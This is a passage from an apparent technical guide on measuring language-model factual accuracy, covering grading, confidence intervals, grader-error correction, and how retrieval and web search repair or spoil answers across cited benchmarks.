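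Published reference answers need checking too. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 SimpleQA questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or because sources disagreed. A company should be more careful about discarding questions, since its users will keep asking ambiguous ones. It can list several acceptable answers for such questions, or count a request for clarification from the model as correct. If it drops them, it should record how many, because the error rate will apply only to the remaining questions.

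Numerical answers need an acceptable range. Haas and colleagues generally required an exact match for counts up to 50, and allowed a margin of about 1% for quantities up to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones. Identifiers and other inherently precise figures had to match exactly. When they added the ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 56.5 to 58.4. The right tolerance depends on the use. A 5% error can be harmless in an estimate of a castle's annual visitors, but usually not in a drug dose or an invoice total.

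### Fixing the settings and keeping questions back

The test should use the same model version, prompt, reasoning effort and temperature as the finished system. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

Testers sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this because it can change the score. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. At the normal temperature, it is right 67% of the time on average. At temperature zero, it always gives the option it is more likely to choose, and is right on 75% of the questions. The lower setting also makes the model's chance of being right vary more between questions, and asking each question repeatedly can't average out that variation.

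Asking each question several times and averaging the results is safer. Miller calculates that if questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions also contributes to the variance. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance. Adding new questions is therefore better than repeating old ones, unless the reference answers take a lot of work to write.

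The tester should divide the questions at random into a development set, for trying out prompts and thresholds, and a held-out set to use only once the system is final. If the system is scored on the same questions used to tune it, the score will be too high. For example, if a team tries 20 prompts on 200 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90%, the best one could score about 4 points too high by luck. In practice the excess would be smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions. Reusing the held-out set after each round of changes gradually turns it into another development set.

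### Grading the answers

The simplest grader is a program that checks whether the answer is identical to the reference, but this can badly understate what a model knows. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Paris Métro station whose owner can be written as "RATP Group" or under the company's full French name. The program would accept only one of these, though both are correct.

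They built YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions from a curated database of facts, and tested open models in two ways. In ordinary decoding, the model wrote its answer freely. In constrained decoding, it could write only names from a list of candidates, spelled as in the reference answers. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, had an F-score of 32.3 with ordinary decoding and 46.0 with constrained decoding. (This F-score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives, because some questions have several.)

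Part of that 13.7-point gain comes from the candidate lists rather than from spelling, because each list hinted at the answer by including only plausible ones for that type of question. When El Hamdani and colleagues used one list of 3.6 million names for every question, the score was 35.8. Standard wording therefore accounts for at most about 3.5 points, and the narrower lists account for the other 10. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the single list produced 8.3 of the 12.2 points gained.

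An earlier study of legal questions, which El Hamdani and colleagues cite, isolates the effect of matching more directly. Mistral 7B's F-score was 7.8% with exact matching and 60.1% when the researchers accepted valid variations. They had to write the matching rules by hand, though, and a general measure of spelling similarity would have been a poor substitute. In the Métro example, the wrong answer "Paris" resembles the full company name more closely than "RATP Group" does.

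Most testers now use a language model as the grader. It handles variations in wording much better but still makes mistakes. To find them, Haas and colleagues had a grader mark each answer ten times at a high temperature, then read the answers on which its marks disagreed most. The typical problem cases were correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information did not exist, and polite evasions. They rewrote the grader's instructions to cover these cases.

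Cheng and colleagues averaged three grades for each answer and let the grader reply "unknown" when it could not tell whether the answer matched. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only grader because a panel of three different models produced the same ranking. This agreement supports the ranking, but all the scores could still be too high or too low.

### How many questions are enough

If a model is right on a share *a* of *n* independent questions, the standard error and the 95% interval are

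$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} \qquad\qquad a \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

If one repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a model that is right on 90% of 400 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval is about 87–93%. If the model answered every question, the interval for its error rate is about 7–13%. The table shows the margin for other numbers of questions.

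| Questions | Margin at 90% accuracy | Margin at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±9.0 points |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | ±4.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±2.8 points |
| 3,500 | ±1.0 points | ±1.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. A test of 400 questions is a sensible size for most first decisions, and the same questions can serve as a pilot for deciding when to retrieve. Comparing one model with and without retrieval needs a different calculation, because both versions answer the same questions.

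The same formula works for the share of wrong answers or refusals. For attempted accuracy, *n* is the number of questions the model tried to answer. If it declined half of the 400 questions, *n* is 200, and an attempted accuracy of 90% has a margin of ±4.2 points.

#### When there are few or no errors

The formula breaks down when a model makes hardly any errors. With none in 300 questions, it gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never be wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the true error rate *e* could be before a clean result became very unlikely:

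$$(1-e)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 1\%$$

A model that gets one question in a hundred wrong still has a 5% chance of answering 300 without a mistake. If a test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 questions with no errors. A single error in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

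For a service where one wrong answer in a thousand would be unacceptable, a test of this size can show that the system is not reliable enough, but it can't show that the system is. The company would need a much larger test or a safeguard such as human review.

#### Claims from the same answer

A tester who checks 20 claims in each of 100 long answers has 2,000 verdicts, but far less information than 2,000 independent questions would provide. If the model confuses two people with the same name in one answer, most of the claims in that answer will be wrong. The usual formula for a confidence interval treats the verdicts as independent, so it gives an interval that is too narrow.

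Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Let *s* be the score of each claim (1 if supported, 0 if not) and *s̄* the average of all *n* scores. For each answer *c*, let *D*_c be the sum of the differences between its claims' scores and that average. Then, to a close approximation,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

When claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations from the average add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows.

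A simpler approximation is useful for planning. If every answer has *m* claims and the correlation between claims in the same answer is *r*, then *n* claims are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 claims are equivalent to about 417. At 90% precision, the margin is ±2.9 points instead of the ±1.3 that the usual formula gives. Checking a few claims in each of many answers is therefore usually better than checking every claim in a few answers.

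The effect can be large. Miller measured it on existing benchmarks with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

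The cluster should be the largest unit whose parts may share an error. In a test of conversations, the cluster is the whole conversation, since a model may repeat an early mistake in later turns. If the tester asks each question five times, the five answers form one cluster, so 400 questions give 400 clusters. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that does these calculations, and notes that researchers still mostly report scores without error bars.

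### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong answers and passes 95% of right ones. If it marks 10% of a model's answers as wrong, the true error rate is about 6%. Most of the model's answers are right, so rejecting even 5% of those produces many false alarms.

Let *f* be the share of answers that the grader marks as wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers it catches, and *b* the share of right answers it mistakenly rejects. If *e* is the true error rate, then *f* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*b*, and so

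$$e = \frac{f-b}{c-b} = \frac{0.10-0.05}{0.90-0.05} \approx 5.9\%$$

Of every 100 answers, the grader rejects about 5.3 that are wrong and 4.7 that are right, so nearly half of the apparent errors are grading mistakes.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and points out that the direction of the bias depends on the model being tested. With the grader above, the raw score understates a model's accuracy if the true figure is above 67% and overstates it if the true figure is below that. The grader also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.5.

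#### Auditing the grader

To find *c* and *b*, people have to grade some of the answers the grader has graded. They should choose these at random and should not see the grader's verdicts first. Answers on which the grader gives inconsistent verdicts are useful for improving its instructions, but they are unusually difficult, so they can't be used to estimate how often it is wrong overall.

The uncertainty in *c* and *b* adds to the uncertainty in the result. If the audit contains *m*_w wrong answers and *m*_r right ones, the approximate standard error is

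$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{c-b}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + e^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_w} + (1-e)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_r}}$$

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals that accounted for both sources of uncertainty contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw score almost never did.

In the example, suppose that the grader marks 400 answers and people audit 200 others, 12 of which are wrong. The corrected error rate is 5.9%, with a margin of about ±5.0 points. If the company used only the 200 human grades, the margin would be ±3.3 points, so including the automatic grades makes the estimate less precise.

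Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. A grader helps most when the model's accuracy is near 50%, and has to be very good when the model is nearly always right. For a model that is 94% accurate, a grader that is equally good on right and wrong answers must be correct more than about 95% of the time, even with unlimited answers to grade. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, met the condition for that task. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. Comparing a short answer with a reference should be easier still, but only an audit can confirm that.

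There is a way to use both sets of grades without this loss. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, favours a method called PPI++, which starts from the human grades and uses the automatic ones to adjust them:

$$e = h + \lambda\,(f - f_a)$$

Here *h* is the error rate that people found in the audited answers, *f*_a is the share of those answers that the grader marked as wrong, and *f* is the share it marked as wrong in the rest. The estimate rises if *f* is higher than *f*_a. The weight λ is chosen to minimise the variance, and is close to zero for a poor grader, so the estimate stays close to *h*. In the example, this method would reduce the margin from ±3.3 to about ±2.7 points.

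For a single test of 400 questions, a company may do better with a simpler procedure, in which a person reads all of the 40 or so answers the grader marks as wrong and clears the 19 or so that are right. This leaves the errors the grader missed among the 360 answers it passed. In the example there would be only about two, but the company can't assume this. If a person checks 100 of the 360 and finds no errors, up to about 3% of the 360 could still be wrong, which would add 2.7 points to the error rate. Reading all 400 is worthwhile when the model is used for something serious.

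#### Why one audit may not serve two models

Measuring the grader's two rates, *c* and *b*, once and applying them to every model saves money on auditing, but it works only if the rates stay the same across models. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, their correction still works if the new model is more or less accurate than the audited one. Fiedler found that the rates can change a great deal from one model to another.

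Fiedler compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores with Mistral Large as the grader put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with a single shared audit widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Because the interval excluded zero, the wrong result looked statistically significant.

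This happened because the grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference *c* − *b*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this difference, so a worse grader magnifies any mismatch between the models. PPI++, with a separate audit for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

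These were very poor graders, and one with *c* − *b* near 0.85 would do much less damage. But a shared audit can mislead even when the grader looks equally good on both models. In mathematics, Gemma and Qwen were almost level, and the audit showed no clear difference in how well Mistral Large graded them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

The safest audit therefore uses a random sample of the answers being tested, with a new sample for each model. Alongside the error rate, a company should record whether it corrected the raw score, how many answers people audited and which model produced them, the values of *c* and *b* with their intervals, and which sources of random variation the final interval covers. If *c* − *b* is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and warns against choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

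## Measuring what retrieval repairs and what it spoils

Retrieval can correct an answer that the model would have got wrong, but it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. To measure how often each happens, a company can ask its model the same questions closed-book and with retrieval, then compare the two answers to each question. Comparing only the overall accuracy figures can miss most of these changes, because corrections and new errors offset each other. In one experiment, retrieval changed 28% of the answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, but accuracy rose by only about one and a half points.

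### Asking each question twice

The rescue rate is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong closed-book but right with retrieval. The harm rate is the share that it gets right closed-book but wrong with retrieval. All other questions get the same grade both times, so

$$\text{net gain} = \text{rescue rate} - \text{harm rate}$$

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) measured both rates for Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025. The table shows how 400 trivia questions would divide at the rates reported for Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion parameters) when it read five Wikipedia passages.

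| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 163 | 53 |
| Wrong closed-book | 59 | 125 |

Retrieval rescues 59 answers and harms 53, for a net gain of six.

The rescue and harm rates are shares of all questions, whereas *g* and *l* in Pandey's formula are shares of the model's failures and of its correct answers, so the rescue rate equals *u* · *g* and the harm rate equals (1 − *u*) · *l*. Here retrieval repairs about a third of the 184 failures and spoils about a quarter of the 216 correct answers. The rescue and harm rates describe the effect on the model tested, while *g* and *l* are more useful for guessing the effect on a model that knows more or less.

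The two runs should use the same model version, reasoning effort and grader. If the prompt used with retrieval also includes an instruction to be brief or careful, the comparison will mix the effect of that instruction with the effect of the documents.

Some answers would change between runs even without retrieval. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on each try for 8% of the questions, and its other answers are stable, two closed-book runs will show a "rescue rate" and a "harm rate" of about 2% each. These random changes don't bias the net gain, because they cancel out on average, but they make retrieval look more disruptive than it is. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model always choose the most probable next token. A company whose system uses a higher temperature can run the closed-book test twice and count how many grades change.

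Refusals need their own row and column because a two-by-two table of right and wrong answers can hide an increase in errors. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong, and declines 30. With retrieval, it answers 75 correctly, gets 20 wrong, and declines 5. It gets 15 more right, but its wrong answers double. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a refusal scores zero, retrieval raises the total score from 50 to 55. If a wrong answer loses nine points instead, retrieval lowers the total from −30 to −105.

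### Good passages and poor ones

Dong and colleagues took about 2,000 questions from each of three public collections: TriviaQA (trivia questions), Natural Questions (Google searches) and MS MARCO (Bing searches). The models gave short answers with reasoning switched off.

The passages came from two sources. In the "pool" condition, the search system only had to rank each question's own small set of candidate passages, which usually contained the answer. In the Wikipedia condition, the same system searched 3.5 million passages. All figures in the table are percentages of questions.

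| Questions and model | Passages from | Right, closed-book | Right, one passage | Right, five passages | Rescue rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | Pools | 54.1 | 77.7 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | Pools | 23.7 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| MS MARCO, Qwen3-8B | Pools | 14.7 | 30.4 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 54.1 | 52.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
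| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 23.7 | 27.8 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | 68.2 | 57.0 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | 34.8 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

The benefit of retrieval depended heavily on the source of the passages. On TriviaQA, five pool passages raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 30 points, while five Wikipedia passages raised it by 1.4. The pool results show what a nearly ideal search could achieve. A company that tests retrieval on hand-picked documents has a setup similar to the pool condition, and should expect worse results once the system has to search the whole archive.

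In three of the four tests, scores were lower with one Wikipedia passage than with none. Adding more passages recovered part of the loss. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B fell from 68.2% closed-book to 57.0% with one passage, then recovered to 61.6% with five. With the pools, most of the gain came from the first passage, so using fewer passages to save money lowers scores only a little when the search is good but may lower them a lot when it is poor.

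Wikipedia passages lowered the larger model's accuracy on TriviaQA but slightly raised the smaller model's. Despite this drop, the larger model does not seem to handle passages badly, judging by the shares of failures repaired and correct answers spoiled. The table gives these shares, calculated from the results for five Wikipedia passages.

| Questions and model | Failures, closed-book | Failures repaired (*g*) | Correct answers spoiled (*l*) | Break-even failure rate |
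|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 46% | 32% | 24% | 43% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 32% | 29% | 23% | 44% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | 76% | 22% | 35% | 62% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-32B | 65% | 19% | 36% | 66% |

On each set of questions, retrieval repaired a similar share of both models' failures and spoiled a similar share of their correct answers, but the larger model had fewer failures to repair and more correct answers to lose. Using the smaller model's *g* and *l*, one would predict a loss of 6.5 points for the larger model on TriviaQA, close to the measured loss of 6.6. The prediction was less accurate on Natural Questions, where the expected change was a gain of 2.1 points and the measured change was a loss of 0.2.

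When a company upgrades its model but keeps an old search system, retrieval that used to help can therefore start to reduce accuracy. This evidence comes from only two models in one family, and neither could write its own queries or reject a bad result and search again. A current model with those abilities may well spoil far fewer answers.

#### When retrieval changes the wording

Dong and colleagues first counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. They then rescored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference and penalises extra words. Giving Qwen3-32B five Wikipedia passages made almost no difference to its score on Natural Questions under the first, more lenient rule (34.8% and 34.6%), but lowered its F1 score from 26.4 to 21.5.

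Qwen3-32B wrote longer answers when it had passages to read. The lenient rule ignores the extra words and may accept a wrong answer that happens to mention the right one, while F1 counts them as errors. Neither score shows whether the model became less truthful. For Qwen3-8B on the same questions, both scores rose by nearly 9 points, so we can be more confident that retrieval helped.

Anyone comparing answers with and without retrieval should check whether the answers changed in length and read some of the pairs. A grader that judges meaning is probably less sensitive to length, but people still need to check its judgments on answers both with and without retrieval.

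### How many questions the comparison needs

Both runs use the same questions, so the margin depends on how many answers change from right to wrong or the reverse. Let *R* be the rescue rate, *H* the harm rate and *n* the number of questions. The standard error of the net gain is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R+H-(R-H)^2}{n}}$$

For Qwen3-8B with Wikipedia passages, *R* is 0.147 and *H* is 0.132, so the measured gain would be about 1.5 points. With 400 questions, the standard error of that gain is 2.6 points and the 95% margin is ±5.2 points, which gives an interval from −3.7 to +6.7. Testing each condition on a separate set of 400 questions would widen the margin to about ±6.9 points.

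McNemar's test uses only the answers whose grades changed. Of these 112 answers, 59 improved and 53 got worse. Tossing a fair coin 112 times would give a split at least this uneven more than half the time.

Even with all 1,997 questions, the margin of error is ±2.3 points, so the experiment does not show whether five Wikipedia passages help or hurt this model on trivia. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.5 points would need nearly 10,000 questions.

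Few companies need that much precision. An interval from −3.7 to +6.7 already rules out a gain of 10 points, so a company that needs a gain that large to justify the cost of retrieval can reject it. Testing 400 questions is also enough to detect larger effects. The margin is about ±5 points for both the 30-point gain from the TriviaQA pools and Qwen3-32B's 6.6-point loss, so both intervals exclude zero.

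The table gives approximate margins for planning, assuming a small net gain. The first column is the rescue rate plus the harm rate.

| Answers that change | 400 questions | 1,000 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±2.2 points | ±1.4 points | ±1.0 points |
| 10% | ±3.1 points | ±2.0 points | ±1.4 points |
| 30% | ±5.4 points | ±3.4 points | ±2.4 points |

A reliable model with good search tends to fall in the upper rows, because retrieval changes few of its answers. A company can run 100 questions first, see what share of the answers change, and then decide how many more questions it needs.

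Dong and colleagues tested how often a 400-question pilot leads to the right choice. For each setting, they drew 200 pilots at random. The candidates included fixed options, such as never retrieving or always reading five passages, and gates, which decide question by question whether to retrieve. From each pilot, they picked the fastest candidate whose accuracy was within one point of the best fixed option's.

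With the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pools, 98% of the pilots led to the same choice as the full data. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, only 17% did. In that setting, 56% of the pilots led to an option whose accuracy on the remaining questions was more than a point below that of the best fixed option. A more cautious rule reduced this to 10%. The rule was to choose a faster option only if the lower end of the interval for the accuracy difference was above −1 point, and otherwise to keep the fixed option that was most accurate in the pilot.

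### Small models

In the experiment behind Pandey's formula, retrieval reduced the accuracy of every model that had answered any questions correctly without it. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model. Retrieval repaired 8.0% of its failures but spoiled 51.2% of its correct answers. The repairs raised its accuracy by 6.5 points and the spoiled answers lowered it by 9.5, a net loss of 3 points.

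Poor search explains part of this. The archive held 500,000 passages, and the top five results contained the answer for only 28% of Natural Questions items and 21% of HotpotQA items, which require combining facts. Pandey therefore also gave the models a passage known to contain the answer. With these passages, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed alone and still missed 41.6% of those it had answered correctly alone, for a net gain of 4.2 points.

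Dong and colleagues' results show that small models can make good use of retrieved text. In one of their smaller runs, on 591 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.1% closed-book to 67.2% with five pool passages. Pandey's conclusion that models of up to 7 billion parameters can't make good use of retrieved text therefore doesn't hold as a general rule.

Several differences could account for the gap. Pandey's models were older, and all but one stored their weights at reduced precision to save memory. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, also did worse with retrieval, falling from 24.0% to 17.5% on 200 questions, so reduced precision can't be the whole explanation. Pandey also required an exact match, so an answer that correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia was marked wrong because it added when the country chose it. Accepting such answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

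Pandey's results are a good reason to test a small model before giving it retrieval, but they do not show that a current small model with decent search would lose accuracy.

### Poor search or poor reading

When a system with retrieval gives a wrong answer, the search or the model's use of the results may be at fault. These faults have different remedies, so it helps to know which is more common. If the system gets 80 of 400 questions wrong, a person can read the retrieved text for all 80 and judge whether a careful reader could have answered each question from that text alone.

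If the retrieved text was insufficient to answer the question, the archive may lack the fact or the search may have missed it. A better model can at most recognise the gap and decline to answer. If the text was sufficient, improving the search won't help, but a different prompt or model might.

Checking only whether the text contains the correct answer is quicker but less reliable, because a passage about exports could mention Denmark without saying that the Jutland peninsula is there. Pandey acknowledges that some passages chosen for containing the answer may have mentioned it only incidentally, which would make the models look worse at reading than they were.

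Even this rough check can be informative. In a 200-question pilot, Pandey separated cases where the retrieved text contained the answer from cases where it didn't. Pandey's percentages imply the following counts for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Retrieved text | Questions | Right, closed-book | Right, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the answer | 70 | 26 | 19 |
| Did not contain it | 130 | 13 | 5 |

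About half of the loss occurred on questions for which the search had found the answer. Telling the model to use the passages only if they helped, and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge, gained just one correct answer in 200.

Pandey also sorted 2,588 failures in which the supplied passage contained the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, 61% of the failed replies had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% the model declined or hedged. Qwen2.5-3B replied that it could not tell from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, although the passage named Andrew Lloyd Webber. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, it named the film's star, Liam Neeson.

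Retrieved text can also contradict what the model learned in training, or contradict itself. In Dong and colleagues' study, Wikipedia passages often displaced correct answers that the model had given closed-book. Comparing *g* and *l* doesn't show why, so a person should also read the answers that retrieval harmed, which number only 53 in the 400-question example.

Some of these may not have been harmed. If a club has changed its coach since the tester wrote the reference answer, a model is marked right for repeating the old name from memory and wrong for finding the new one. If the search instead returned an old page, the company may need to remove outdated documents or show the model their dates.

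### Strong models with web search

Web search nearly eliminates errors on many short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. Kalai and colleagues measured 49% on the same benchmark without search. The two studies may have used different settings, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the rescue and harm rates. Any answers that search harmed are among the 4.9% that were wrong with search, so the harm rate can't exceed 4.9%, and the rescue rate must be between about 46% and 51%. Around 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so the true harm rate is probably lower.

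Search changes very little if the model already makes few errors. In a chart for its 2025 models, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 0.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5 with reasoning and browsing on three sets of prompts from the long-answer tests LongFact and FActScore. On LongFact, GPT-5 models can also reach about 1% without browsing, so a low error rate with browsing on is weak evidence that the browsing is good.

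HalluHard has harder questions and requires citations, so it leaves much more room for improvement. Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
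| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by 29%, so Claude, which had hallucinated more than GPT-5.2 without search, hallucinated less with it. In coding, GPT-5.2 went from hallucinating more than Claude without search to hallucinating much less with it. Newer models have overtaken both, but these reversals are a reason not to choose a model for a search system from closed-book results.

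In two cases the rate was higher with search. GPT-5.2's rose by 2.1 points in law, and Claude's rose by 3.3 points in coding. Both changes could easily be due to chance. The margins of error are about ±3.4 points for law and ±5.0 for coding if every claim or response is independent, and they are probably wider because several claims or responses come from the same conversation. The safer conclusion is that search did not clearly help in these two cases, though it helped the other model in each field.

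HalluHard shows only the net effect of search. It can't provide rescue and harm rates for individual claims, because a model with search writes a different answer containing different claims. A company testing long answers has the same problem, but it can still pair the results by question. For each question, it can calculate the share of unsupported claims in the answers with and without search, then average the differences across questions. The margin of error should then be based on the number of questions, not the number of claims.

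#### Real sources that do not support the answer

On HalluHard, search mostly stopped models from inventing references, but not from misdescribing real ones. For research questions, the table divides failed claims into those whose source did not exist as cited and those whose source was real but did not fully support them. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Source did not exist as cited | Source existed but did not support the claim |
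|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

With search, the unsupported share of claims that cited a real source fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude. GPT-5.2 also cited real sources for many more of its claims, so the share of all its claims that cited a real but unsupportive source hardly changed.

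With search on, nearly all of GPT-5.2's references exist, but almost half of the claims with a real source would fail a check against its text. Real references may therefore make an answer seem more trustworthy than it is. Someone who has to rely on the answer needs to read the relevant passage of each source, or have a checker do it.

Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, many scientific papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results, so a model could find the right paper and still have to guess its contents. Second, GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which are probably easier to open and summarise correctly.

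Claude's lower rate may therefore partly reflect a preference for easier sources. That would suit a student who wants a reliable overview better than a researcher who needs the original study. A company testing a search system should record what kinds of sources the system cites as well as whether they support the answer, and should check that the system can open the file formats of the company's important documents.

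The comparison covers only these two models. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links it returned, and the open models' interfaces had no built-in search. A company can add its own search system to an open model, but the result would depend on that system as well as the model.

### Do closed-book scores predict scores with search?

They do so only weakly in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 results. Besides FACTS Parametric and FACTS Search, their suite includes FACTS Grounding, which measures whether an answer is faithful to a document supplied with the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight models, with margins of roughly ±2 to ±3 points.

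| Model | Parametric (closed-book) | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 64.6 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 33 points closed-book but lost to it by 9 with search. Across all eight models, the correlation between closed-book and search scores is about 0.56. It falls to about 0.30 without Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest on both. Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but they show that a model with a poor closed-book score can still do well with search.

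The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores does not measure its net gain from retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% and 63.9%, but search may still have helped it, because the questions in FACTS Search may be harder. Measuring each model's gain would require testing it on the same questions with and without search.

Part of Claude's improvement may come from questions that it would decline closed-book but could answer with evidence from search. Searching also takes skills that a closed-book test doesn't measure, such as writing good queries and noticing when the first results are inadequate. Knowledge helps with these skills, as the "MCP" example suggested, but doesn't replace them.

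The same model can lead both closed-book and search benchmarks. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led FACTS Parametric with 78.9% and FACTS Search with 85.6%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Closed-book scores are least useful for choosing among lower-ranked models, which are often the cheaper ones a company is considering.

The suite's overall score hides these differences because it is the average of four tests, the fourth of which concerns images (Google DeepMind, 2025). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same overall score, 61.8 and 62.1, but GPT-5 scores 14 points higher with search and Gemini scores 7 points higher closed-book.

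The Grounding score, which measures faithfulness to a supplied document, has almost no correlation with the Search score across the eight models. o3, for example, had one of the better Search scores but by far the lowest Grounding score. Grounding is therefore more relevant for an assistant that answers from a contract or manual the user uploads, and Search is more relevant for one that has to find its own sources. Neither closely matches an assistant that searches a company's own archive, so a paired test on that archive will be more informative than either score.

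## Deciding question by question when to retrieve

A gate is a rule for deciding, for each question, whether to retrieve. A perfect gate would retrieve whenever doing so corrects the model's answer and skip retrieval whenever it would make a correct answer wrong. Real gates achieve only part of this, and many take longer than retrieving every time.

The usual gate works like this:

1. The model answers the question closed-book.
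2. The system computes a confidence signal for that answer, such as the average log-probability of its tokens.
3. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the user gets the closed-book answer.
4. If it doesn't, the system retrieves documents and the model answers again with the documents in its prompt.

The developer tries several thresholds on a development set and keeps the one that gives the most accurate answers. Only the order of the confidence scores matters for choosing the threshold. When Dong and colleagues calibrated their scores, the calibration error fell sharply, but the gates made the same decisions as before in all 50 combinations of setting and signal they checked.

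This kind of gate misses errors that the model makes confidently. Elbadry and colleagues also found that confidence is almost useless for spotting facts that have changed since training. Questions about prices, office-holders or stock levels should therefore trigger a search whatever the confidence score.

### An early gate based on popularity

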